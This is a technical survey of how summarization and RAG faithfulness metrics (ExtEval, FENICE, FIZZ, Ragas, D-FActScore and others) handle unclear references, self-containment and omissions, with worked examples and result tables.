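The share of summaries counted as faulty depends heavily on which errors are included. At most 81 summaries (63 plus 18), or 5%, had an error that breaks entailment. At least 403 of the 484 faulty summaries had only less severe problems. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the source didn't entail about 30% of abstractive summaries on the same dataset. The comparable figure for extractive summaries is about 5%, because their 30.3% also includes the less severe problems.

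The case for calling an unclear reference unfaithful is that readers may guess wrong about what it refers to. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the source is "Jack eats an orange. John eats an apple." The summary "He eats an apple" is accurate only if "he" is John. A reader who thinks "he" is Jack will believe something false, even though the system copied the source correctly.

It is still more useful to treat both coreference errors as failures of self-containment. A copied sentence is almost always faithful when read with its article. In the summary, incomplete coreference leaves the sentence without a definite meaning, while incorrect coreference gives it a clear but different one, like the claim that Miller "has been described as an architect". Restoring the missing name or phrase fixes either error, whereas a date that the system made up has to be removed or corrected. An evaluation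 should report incorrect coreference separately, though, because it leads readers to believe something that the article doesn't support.

A summary also provides its own context. If its first sentence names Ana Ruiz, the second can call her "she". Zhang and colleagues therefore judged each summary as a whole and did not require every sentence to stand alone.

### Why faithfulness metrics miss these errors

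Zhang and colleagues compared five existing metrics with the human labels. ROUGE-2 measures shared wording, and BERTScore uses a language model to measure similarity in meaning. FactCC and DAE test entailment, and QuestEval generates questions and compares the answers from the two texts. The table shows each metric's correlation with the labels, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The last column shows its correlation with the number of problem types in each summary.

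| Metric | Incorrect coreference | Incomplete coreference | All five problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | -0.04 |
| FactCC | -0.04 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| DAE | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| QuestEval | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| ExtEval (new) | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

An entailment metric can reasonably ignore incomplete coreference, since the article still entails the summary, but it should catch incorrect coreference. FactCC and DAE probably miss these errors because FactCC checks one sentence at a time and DAE one grammatical link at a time. A copied sentence matches the article perfectly, and the error appears only when someone reads it alongside the other sentences in the summary.

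Zhang and colleagues designed ExtEval for these problems. It runs a coreference model, which groups words that refer to the same person or thing, on the article and the summary separately. If a word belongs to different groups in the two texts, ExtEval reports incorrect coreference. If a group in the summary starts with a pronoun or a phrase like "the man", and the article introduced that person earlier, it reports incomplete coreference. Other parts of ExtEval check for linking words separated from the text they connect to and for differences in sentiment between the article and the summary.

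The comparison may make ExtEval look better than it is, because the annotators had seen the same coreference model's output as an aid, though they were told it made mistakes. ExtEval also missed more than half of the incorrect coreferences that people found. But 28 of its 32 warnings were right, and a simple program that inserted the article's first mention of the person or thing fixed 16 of those 28 errors.

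### What happens to a pronoun in a claim-based metric

Claim-based metrics split the summary into claims before comparing it with the article. Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli (2024), in *FENICE*, describe one that works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5, or a smaller model trained to imitate it, extracts claims from the summary.
2. An NLI model compares each claim with every sentence in the article. The score is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, and the metric keeps the best-scoring sentence.
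3. A coreference model finds other names for the people and things in that sentence, and the NLI model tries the sentence again with those names.
4. If the score is still below 0.8, the NLI model tries five-sentence passages and the whole article.
5. The metric averages the claims' scores.

The third step helps when the article uses a description where the claim uses a name. In one example, the claim is about the rugby player Billy Vunipola, and the matching sentence calls him "the 24-years-old player". The NLI model gave this pair a score of only 0.6, so FENICE puts his name into the article's sentence and scores the pair again.

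FENICE has no such step for the claims. It prompts the extractor to avoid pronouns "if possible" and not to introduce new words. The extractor can therefore replace "she" with a name from elsewhere in the summary, but the pronoun stays if the name isn't in the summary.

Suppose an article reads: "Mara Bell designed the Delta drug trial. Ana Ruiz joined it in March 2025. She left after three weeks." The table shows what should happen to two invented summaries:

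| Summary | Claim from its last sentence | Does the article entail the claim? | Does the metric notice the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She left after three weeks. | She left after three weeks. | Yes | No |
| Mara Bell designed the Delta drug trial. She left after three weeks. | She left after three weeks. | Yes | No |
| Mara Bell designed the Delta drug trial. She left after three weeks. | Mara Bell left after three weeks. | No | Yes |

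The metric can't detect the missing referent in the first summary. It detects the wrong referent in the second only if the extractor replaces "she" with the name a reader would infer. Even then, averaging can hide the error, because a summary with one bad claim in ten still scores about 0.9.

*FIZZ* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) scores a summary by its lowest claim score instead of the average, and resolves references in both the summary and the article before comparing them. On summaries with human faithfulness labels, balanced accuracy was 64.8% without resolving references, 66.7% when they were resolved only in the article, 66.4% only in the summary, and 69.2% in both. In one case, the NLI model gave a claim about Chris Gunter a score of 0.09 when the article's sentence used "he", and 0.83 when it used his name.

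The whole gain came from CNN/DailyMail summaries, where accuracy rose from 63.2% to 72.2%. Accuracy stayed at about 66% on XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries. Yang and colleagues think the results differ because CNN/DailyMail summaries copy more from their articles. Another likely reason is that a one-sentence summary has no earlier sentence for a pronoun to refer to.

These results show that resolving references helps a metric judge faithfulness, but not that the metric can recognise an unclear summary. Neither metric scores clarity separately. In FENICE, longer passages raised accuracy by 10.1 points, compared with 2.7 for resolving references. But, as with any longer premise, the extra text can also make a vague claim harder to notice.

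Preparing summaries for a faithfulness test can make them less clear. Scirè and colleagues also tested FENICE on summaries of stories, after removing titles, genres and authors' names from the summaries, which they considered irrelevant. One summary originally named Isaac Asimov's "Let's Get Together", but the edited version began "The story depicts". Removing these details makes sense if the story's text doesn't give them, but someone who read only the edited summary wouldn't know which story it was about.

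Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues list FENICE among the extractors they tested on peer reviews, but say it uses dependency parsing, a form of grammatical analysis. The FENICE extractor that Scirè and colleagues describe is a language model, so the peer-review results may not apply to it.

### An early two-step check

People can spot a nonsensical sentence if asked to look for one. In a pilot study, Durmus and colleagues found that crowd workers disagreed about the faithfulness of incoherent sentences, such as one in which "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3". They therefore separated the question of whether a sentence made sense from the question of whether it was faithful. Rashkin and colleagues did something similar a year later for Attributable to Identified Sources.

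Five workers first saw a summary sentence without its article and decided whether it was meaningful or nonsensical. If at least four called it meaningful, it could go on to the second step, where workers saw the article and judged whether the sentence was faithful. If it wasn't, they also said whether the information was missing from the article or conflicted with it.

For the four systems tested on CNN/DailyMail, the average share of workers who called a sentence meaningful ranged from 83% to 98%. Among sentences that reached the second step, 64% to 95% of judgements were "faithful". For the three systems tested on XSum, whose summaries reuse much less of the article's wording, the ranges were 66% to 90% for meaningfulness and 39% to 61% for faithfulness. The systems are long obsolete, but the results show that a sentence can easily make sense and still be unfaithful to the article.

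The first step is weaker than a test of self-containment. "He resigned on Saturday" is meaningful and grammatical, so it would pass even if readers could not tell who "he" was. Durmus and colleagues also excluded any sentence copied word for word from all or part of a source sentence, because they expected such sentences to be grammatical and faithful. This removed about 70% of one system's CNN/DailyMail output, including the kind of sentence that Zhang and colleagues later found could mislead.

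### Benchmarks and leaderboards in 2025 and 2026

Recent benchmarks test whether the source supports a summary, but usually don't test whether the summary makes sense on its own. The company Vectara runs the best-known leaderboard, which has ranked LLMs since 2023 by how often their summaries contain hallucinations, meaning unsupported content. Vectara has since replaced the original dataset because the top models' scores had become too close to distinguish.

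*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces FaithJudge, which ranks models by their hallucinations on four sets of tasks, two of which are article summarization. FaithJudge gives its LLM judge other models' responses to the same source, along with people's notes on the errors in those responses.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* includes a second version of FACTS Grounding, which evaluates summaries and other long responses. Its judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, fail a response if any informative claim lacks support. As in the first version, they also reject responses that don't properly address the request.

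*Thomson* (2026), a report on a new model, uses summaries from 2019 and 2020 datasets to test how well the model judges whether an article directly supports its summary. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to check summaries of financial texts for ten types of error, including swapped entities, wrong numbers and missing qualifiers.

None of the five gives self-containment its own score:

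| Evaluation | How it treats self-containment |
|---|---|
| Vectara's leaderboard | Ignores it |
| FaithJudge | Ignores it |
| FACTS Grounding | Ignores it, although the judges may reject a very vague response |
| Summary tests in *Thomson* | Ignore it |
| Judge in *From Tokens to Semantics* | Folds part of it into faithfulness |

The financial judge could label an "it" that points to the wrong company as a swapped entity, and a missing limit on a claim as an omitted qualifier. But none of its ten categories covers an "it" that refers to nothing.

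Ignoring self-containment is easier to defend in FACTS Grounding than in a test of news summaries, because the users in FACTS Grounding have supplied the document and asked the question. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) found in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* that LLM judges are usually the metric that best matches human ratings of faithfulness. But even a better judge can approve an unclear summary if it is asked only about support.

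### Copying sentences, then rewriting them

A summarizer can try to meet both criteria by copying sentences from the source and then fixing references that are unclear out of context. Potluri, Xu and Choi (2023) tested this in *Concise Answers to Complex Questions* on long answers, most of them from a Reddit forum. Annotators chose the sentences that best answered each question. A T5 model trained on the data from Choi and colleagues then rewrote the first chosen sentence if it needed context.

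One answer explained car sickness with the sentence "When these parts send conflicting information, the brain doesn't know which is right". The model replaced "these parts" with "the eyes, ears, and muscles" and changed nothing else. Annotators had rated the original as a partial answer to the question and rated the new version as a full one.

Potluri and colleagues reviewed 50 of the model's edits to forum and web-based answers. They found that 42 preserved the meaning without adding false content and 44 left no unclear references, so between 36 and 42 of the edits met both criteria.

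They also ran a user study in two stages. Annotators first saw the question and the summary, and rated whether the summary was fluent and answered the question. They then saw the full answer and rated faithfulness. These are the results for the 63 summaries that the model had changed, along with GPT-3's summaries of the same answers:

| Summary | Fluent | Fully answers the question | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
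| Copied sentences | 83.6% | 56.6% | 83.1% |
| Copied, then rewritten | 93.7% | 70.4% | 84.1% |
| GPT-3 | 94.1% | 71.4% | 85.2% |

Rewriting made the summaries more fluent and more useful without making them less faithful. But annotators weren't asked directly whether references were clear, and they could use the original question to interpret the summary. When rating faithfulness, they also had to consider whether the summary captured the main idea of the answer, which helps explain why copied sentences scored only 83%.

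A 2022 version of GPT-3 did as well without copying, so quality is no longer a strong reason to use this method. Its remaining advantage is that the changes are easy to check. A verifier can concentrate on the few words the rewriter added or replaced, because the rest is copied from the source.

The method helps less when a sentence depends on a whole explanation. The model classed 34% of the sentences it received from the Reddit answers as impossible to fix with small edits, and left them unchanged. Potluri and colleagues also examined 60 fluent summaries, from all the systems they tested, that were inadequate even though the full answer was good. About 60% of these needed a few more sentences from the answer, which would have made them clearer but longer.

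## How evaluations of retrieval-augmented answers treat the two criteria

In a RAG system, context can disappear when a program cuts the documents into passages before the search, and again when an evaluator splits the model's answer into claims. Most evaluations score only whether the passages support the claims.

### Passages that lose their context

Suppose a program splits the Ruiz text into its two sentences, and a search returns only "She left after three weeks." A model answering a question about Mara Bell, the trial's designer, might then say that Bell left after three weeks. A faithfulness judge given the same passage could approve that answer, because nothing in the passage shows that "she" is Ana Ruiz.

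Choi and colleagues tested whether rewriting sentences to stand alone makes them easier to search. They split about 7,000 Wikipedia articles in four ways: into paragraphs, 100-word windows, sentences, and sentences decontextualized by their largest T5 model. The model changed about 60% of the 868,000 sentences, for example by expanding "Bush" to "George H.W. Bush". For each question, a program ranked the pieces by the words they shared with the question, then went down the list until it found one containing the answer.

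Short pieces have an advantage because they take less computation to read. Choi and colleagues estimate the computation needed to read a question of q tokens with a passage of c tokens as (q + 1 + c)², since a language model's work grows roughly with the square of the text's length. For a 10-token question, a 100-token passage takes 111², or 12,321, and a 25-token sentence takes 36², or 1,296. A model can therefore read nine such sentences with the computation needed for one passage.

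By this measure, decontextualized sentences came close to the 100-word windows while using a tenth of the resources. They also beat the original sentences, and since both sets had the same boundaries, the gain must come from the rewriting. The experiment may understate this gain, because every piece of text came with its article's title, which gave the original sentences some context too. But a sentence counted as correct if it contained the answer's words, so the result doesn't show that a reader could understand the sentence.

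In a separate study, Choi and colleagues asked raters to compare two answers to each of 150 questions, an original Wikipedia sentence and a version that people had decontextualized. Raters preferred the decontextualized sentence in 48% of ratings and the original in 28%, with no preference in the rest. All the original sentences needed editing, so the preference would probably be weaker for a random sample.

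### Searching by proposition

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dense X Retrieval*, split the whole of English Wikipedia into propositions, which they define as minimal, self-contained statements that together carry the meaning of the text. GPT-4 wrote propositions for 42,000 passages, and a smaller model trained on these split the rest. In total, 41 million passages averaging 58.5 words became 257 million propositions averaging 11.2 words.

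They then gave LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023, up to 500 tokens of retrieved text in each format. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over five question sets, for four search models:

| Search model | Passages | Sentences | Propositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.6 |
| Contriever | 34.1 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| DPR | 34.3 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
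| GTR | 38.5 | 40.1 | 41.3 |

Propositions did best with every search model, but switching from passages to ordinary sentences produced more than half of each gain over passages. Propositions are shorter than sentences and also include added context, so either difference could explain the remaining gain of 0.7 to 1.7 points. The experiment by Choi and colleagues is better evidence that context itself helps.

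Chen and colleagues also checked the propositions from 50 passages by hand and counted the two kinds of failure separately. Of the smaller model's 445 propositions, 14 (3.1%) could not stand alone and 6 (1.3%) were not faithful to the passage. If those rates hold for all of Wikipedia, the index contains about 8 million propositions that cannot stand alone and 3.5 million that are unfaithful.

An unfaithful proposition does more damage in an index than in a list of extracted claims, because the RAG system treats it as evidence. A model can repeat the error in its answer, and a judge that compares the answer with the same proposition will find the answer fully supported. A safer design searches the propositions but gives the original passages to the model and the judge. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues searched propositions and returned the passages they came from. The share of questions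 with an answer in the top five passages rose by 2.6 to 12 points, depending on the search model.

### The usual faithfulness score

Evaluators usually score the finished answer with a simple ratio:

faithfulness = supported statements / all statements

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) describes an evaluation tool that computes faithfulness with two LLM prompts. The first splits the answer into statements, and the second decides whether the retrieved passages support each one. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also defines faithfulness in terms of the claims that the context supports. In an example from the tool's *Faithfulness* documentation page, an answer correctly gives Germany as Einstein's birthplace but misstates his birth date. Only one of its two statements is supported, so it scores 0.5.

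FActScore uses the same arithmetic but measures factuality against Wikipedia, so a true statement from the model's memory can pass under FActScore and fail under Ragas.

Ragas originally prompted the model to produce one or more statements from each sentence, with no mention of pronouns. Version 0.3 has a stricter prompt, which requires "fully understandable statements" and forbids pronouns. *RAGASのプロンプトを理解する* (2025), a Japanese guide to the tool's source code, reproduces this prompt. In the prompt's worked example, an answer that begins "He was a German-born theoretical physicist" becomes a list of statements about Albert Einstein, whose name appears only in the question.

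The guide also includes a harder case, in which the question was whether water freezes at 100 degrees and the whole answer was "No". An LLM with the Ragas prompt correctly produced the statement that water does not freeze at 100 degrees. Extractors can evidently fill in missing context. Ragas prompts them for self-contained statements but scores only whether the passages support those statements, not whether they are self-contained.

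### A four-statement example

Removing pronouns doesn't guarantee clarity. Imagine that a user asks why Ana Ruiz left the Delta drug trial. The search returns the two sentences of the Ruiz text and a passage explaining that the trial tested a migraine treatment. The model answers:

> The Delta drug trial tested a migraine treatment. Ana Ruiz joined it in March 2025. The participant left after three weeks because of side effects.

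An extractor might produce these four statements:

| Statement | Is it self-contained? | Do the passages support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Delta drug trial tested a migraine treatment. | Yes | Yes |
| Ana Ruiz joined the Delta drug trial in March 2025. | Yes | Yes |
| The participant left after three weeks. | No | Yes |
| Ana Ruiz left the Delta drug trial because of side effects. | Yes | No |

The faithfulness score is 3/4. The third statement passes because the judge can tell from the passages who "the participant" is. A joint score, which requires a statement to be both clear and supported, would be 2/4.

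The vague statement does no harm here, since replacing "the participant" with "Ana Ruiz" would leave the score at 0.75. But suppose the search also returns a passage about Ben Cole leaving the trial after three months, and the model confuses the two people and writes that "the participant" left after three months. The passage about Cole supports the vague statement, so the score stays at 0.75. If the extractor had named Ruiz, the statement would have been unsupported and the score would have fallen to 0.5.

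The user's question would have helped the judge here, because it shows that the answer is about Ruiz. Ragas gives the question to the extractor but not to the judge, as its prompts and *Modifying prompts in metrics* show. With the question, the judge would catch more errors of this kind, but it would also accept vague statements more easily, and the score still wouldn't reflect their vagueness.

Vague answers appear even in the documentation of such tools. In an example from the software company Mastra, the request is "Tell me about the company", and the passages and the answer refer only to "the company" without naming it. The answer scores a perfect 1.0. It also gives the number of employees as 500, while one passage gives "around 450-550", so a strict judge would have rejected that claim.

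### What counts as support

A judge may also use its own knowledge to connect the answer with the passages. In another Ragas example, the answer gives the date of "the first superbowl", while the retrieved passage describes the "First AFL–NFL World Championship Game". These are two names for the same game, but the passage doesn't mention the later name. The documentation scores this answer 1.0. Most users would be happy with that, although the passage alone doesn't entail the answer.

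Some tools count a claim as faithful unless the passages contradict it, which is a much weaker requirement than having the passages support it. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared search methods using one such tool, DeepEval. Answers based on retrieved passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902. Answers written without any passages scored 0.978, because there was nothing for them to contradict.

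The paper recommends reading the faithfulness score alongside a score for the answer's relevance. That would not solve this problem, because an answer written entirely from memory can still be relevant. Requiring support from the passages would work better, since an empty set of passages supports almost nothing.

### Judging whole answers or whole sentences

An evaluator can avoid decontextualization by judging the answer as a whole. In FACTS Grounding, for example, judges compare the entire response with the document. In the four-statement example, "the participant" would stay next to the sentence that names Ruiz, so a judge would be more likely to notice a detail that belongs to Cole. But a single verdict doesn't show which part of the answer is wrong.

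Early evidence suggested that splitting an answer into claims works better than judging it whole. Es and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 50 questions about recent events, once with the relevant Wikipedia text and once without it, and had people choose which of the two answers was more faithful. Ragas, which splits answers into claims, matched their choices 95% of the time. The match was 72% when ChatGPT scored each whole answer from 0 to 10, and 54% when it picked the better answer directly.

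This is weak evidence about present systems. Every method in the test used a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and current models are much better at finding a single error in a long text. The task was also easy in one respect, because only one answer in each pair was written with access to the source text. A method can tell such answers apart and still be poor at measuring how faithful a single answer is.

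*ElementCheck* compromises between judging whole answers and judging short claims by splitting only complex sentences. It draws a graph of each sentence, with names and terms as points and a link between any two that the sentence connects. If all the points are connected in one group and no two are more than three links apart, the verifier judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, it judges each link separately, with the full sentence as context. If the evidence leaves some links undecided and refutes none, the system writes a fuller claim around each undecided part and searches again. Among the sentences whose points formed a single group, 88.6% met the three-link limit and stayed whole.

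### True statements, false biography

Splitting has a more serious weakness when two people share a name. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) shows a machine-written biography in which Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American footballer. Wikipedia supports each statement about "Dick Hanley", so the biography gets a FActScore of 100% even though it combines two men into one.

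The problem involves both criteria. In the biography, "Dick Hanley died in 1970" refers to the swimmer, and no source supports it. Out of context, the sentence could refer to either man, and the footballer's page supports it. Because the sentence is not self-contained, the biography's error is hidden. A Ragas-style score would not reveal the error either if the search had returned passages about both men.

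Chiang and Lee propose a corrected measure, D-FActScore, which works as follows:

1. Split the biography into statements.
2. Group the statements that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person.
3. Find the Wikipedia page that best matches each group.
4. Check every statement in the group against that page alone.

Suppose a biography presents Dick Hanley as one person but contains six facts about the swimmer of that name and four about the footballer. FActScore counts all ten as supported. D-FActScore links all ten to the swimmer's page and counts only six as supported, so the score falls to 60%.

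To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belonged to several people on Wikipedia. They asked models to write a biography for each name from five retrieved passages. The passages came with titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the models had the information they needed to keep people apart. Human annotators then checked 100 biographies from each of three models:

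| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama's biographies nearly always seemed to be about one person but described 1.7 people on average. Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee attribute this to Llama copying sentences from the passages, which keeps each statement accurate but doesn't separate the people. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate, clearly labelled biography for each person.

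These models date from 2023, and newer ones probably merge people with the same name less often. But the flaw in the score doesn't depend on the model. It would affect any metric that checks statements separately against sources about several people who share a name.

An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as the human annotators but detected less of the problem. For Llama, the gap between the two scores was 16.4 points with human annotators and 8.9 with the automatic version. The method also needs sources already sorted by person. Wikipedia has a separate page for each person, but on the open web a program would first have to identify which pages are about the same Dick Hanley.

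Adding an identifying detail to each statement, as *Molecular Facts* does, could have the same effect. "Dick Hanley the swimmer died in 1970" would correctly fail. But a rewriter that took the detail from memory instead of the biography could write "Dick Hanley the footballer died in 1970", which is true and hides the error again.

True statements can also be combined into a falsehood when no names are shared. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. Both facts are true, but they are unrelated. D-FActScore doesn't test such links. A verifier could reject the causal link only if the extractor stated it as a separate claim.

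### High scores for short answers

A ratio of supported statements also rewards a model for leaving things out. If the answer about Ana Ruiz consisted only of "Ana Ruiz joined the Delta drug trial in March 2025", its faithfulness would rise from 0.75 to 1.0, even though the user asked why she left.

Ragas has a separate relevance score that should detect this case. An LLM writes several questions that the answer could be responding to, and the score is their average similarity to the real question. A question about when Ruiz joined would differ from one about why she left. But an answer can address the right question and still omit most of the relevant facts, and the score may not reflect the omission.

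In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) measured the omissions directly. Models received Formula 1 race data and had to explain decisions such as when a driver changed tyres. Because the data is structured, a program could list the facts a good explanation should cover, including the laps on which the driver stopped, the tyres used and the finishing position. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that the data supports, which is the usual faithfulness score. Recall is the share of listed facts that the answer correctly includes, and the F1 score combines the two.

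The results for three of the six leading models, in English and Portuguese, were:

| Model | Language | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | English | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 8.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | Portuguese | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | English | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Portuguese | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 11.7 |
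| GPT-5.5 | English | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Portuguese | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 5.4 |

Santillana emphasises that Grok had the highest precision of the six models in Portuguese but the lowest F1 score. However, its precision was only 0.001 higher than GPT-5.5's, and in English it had the best F1 score. Claude's Portuguese result is more convincing evidence that precision and F1 can rank models differently. Claude had the lowest precision, so a ranking by faithfulness alone would put it last. But it had by far the highest F1 score, because its answers covered 84% of the relevant facts and no other model's covered more than 52%.

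The same pattern appeared when the models wrote weather forecasts from official records. In English, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest precision of five models (0.864) and the highest F1 score (0.857), while the most precise model, Grok 4.3, covered about half the facts.

Santillana also tested whether coverage was low because the models had not been told to be thorough. When a new prompt asked five of them to include every fact the data supported, average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and Grok's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. Santillana concludes that prompting does not explain the low coverage, but a request for more detail should hardly make a model leave out so much more. A measurement fault could also explain the drop. Santillana warns that the program can silently record zero coverage when the claim extractor fails, and reports that this briefly reversed a ranking before a second scoring run corrected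 it.

Precision can also be too high, because the program only recognises certain types of claim. One model named "Verstappen" as the teammate a driver was protecting and said the move caused a swing in the championship. Neither detail was in the data, but the program had no category for either, so the answer got a perfect score.

Most RAG questions have no complete list of relevant facts, which makes recall much harder to measure outside structured data. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) uses a reference text as a substitute. It splits both the answer and the reference into claims paired with their citations, then calculates precision and recall from how well these support one another. The recall score can't account for relevant facts missing from the reference, and a claim that identifies someone only as "the participant" could still be matched to a claim about someone else.
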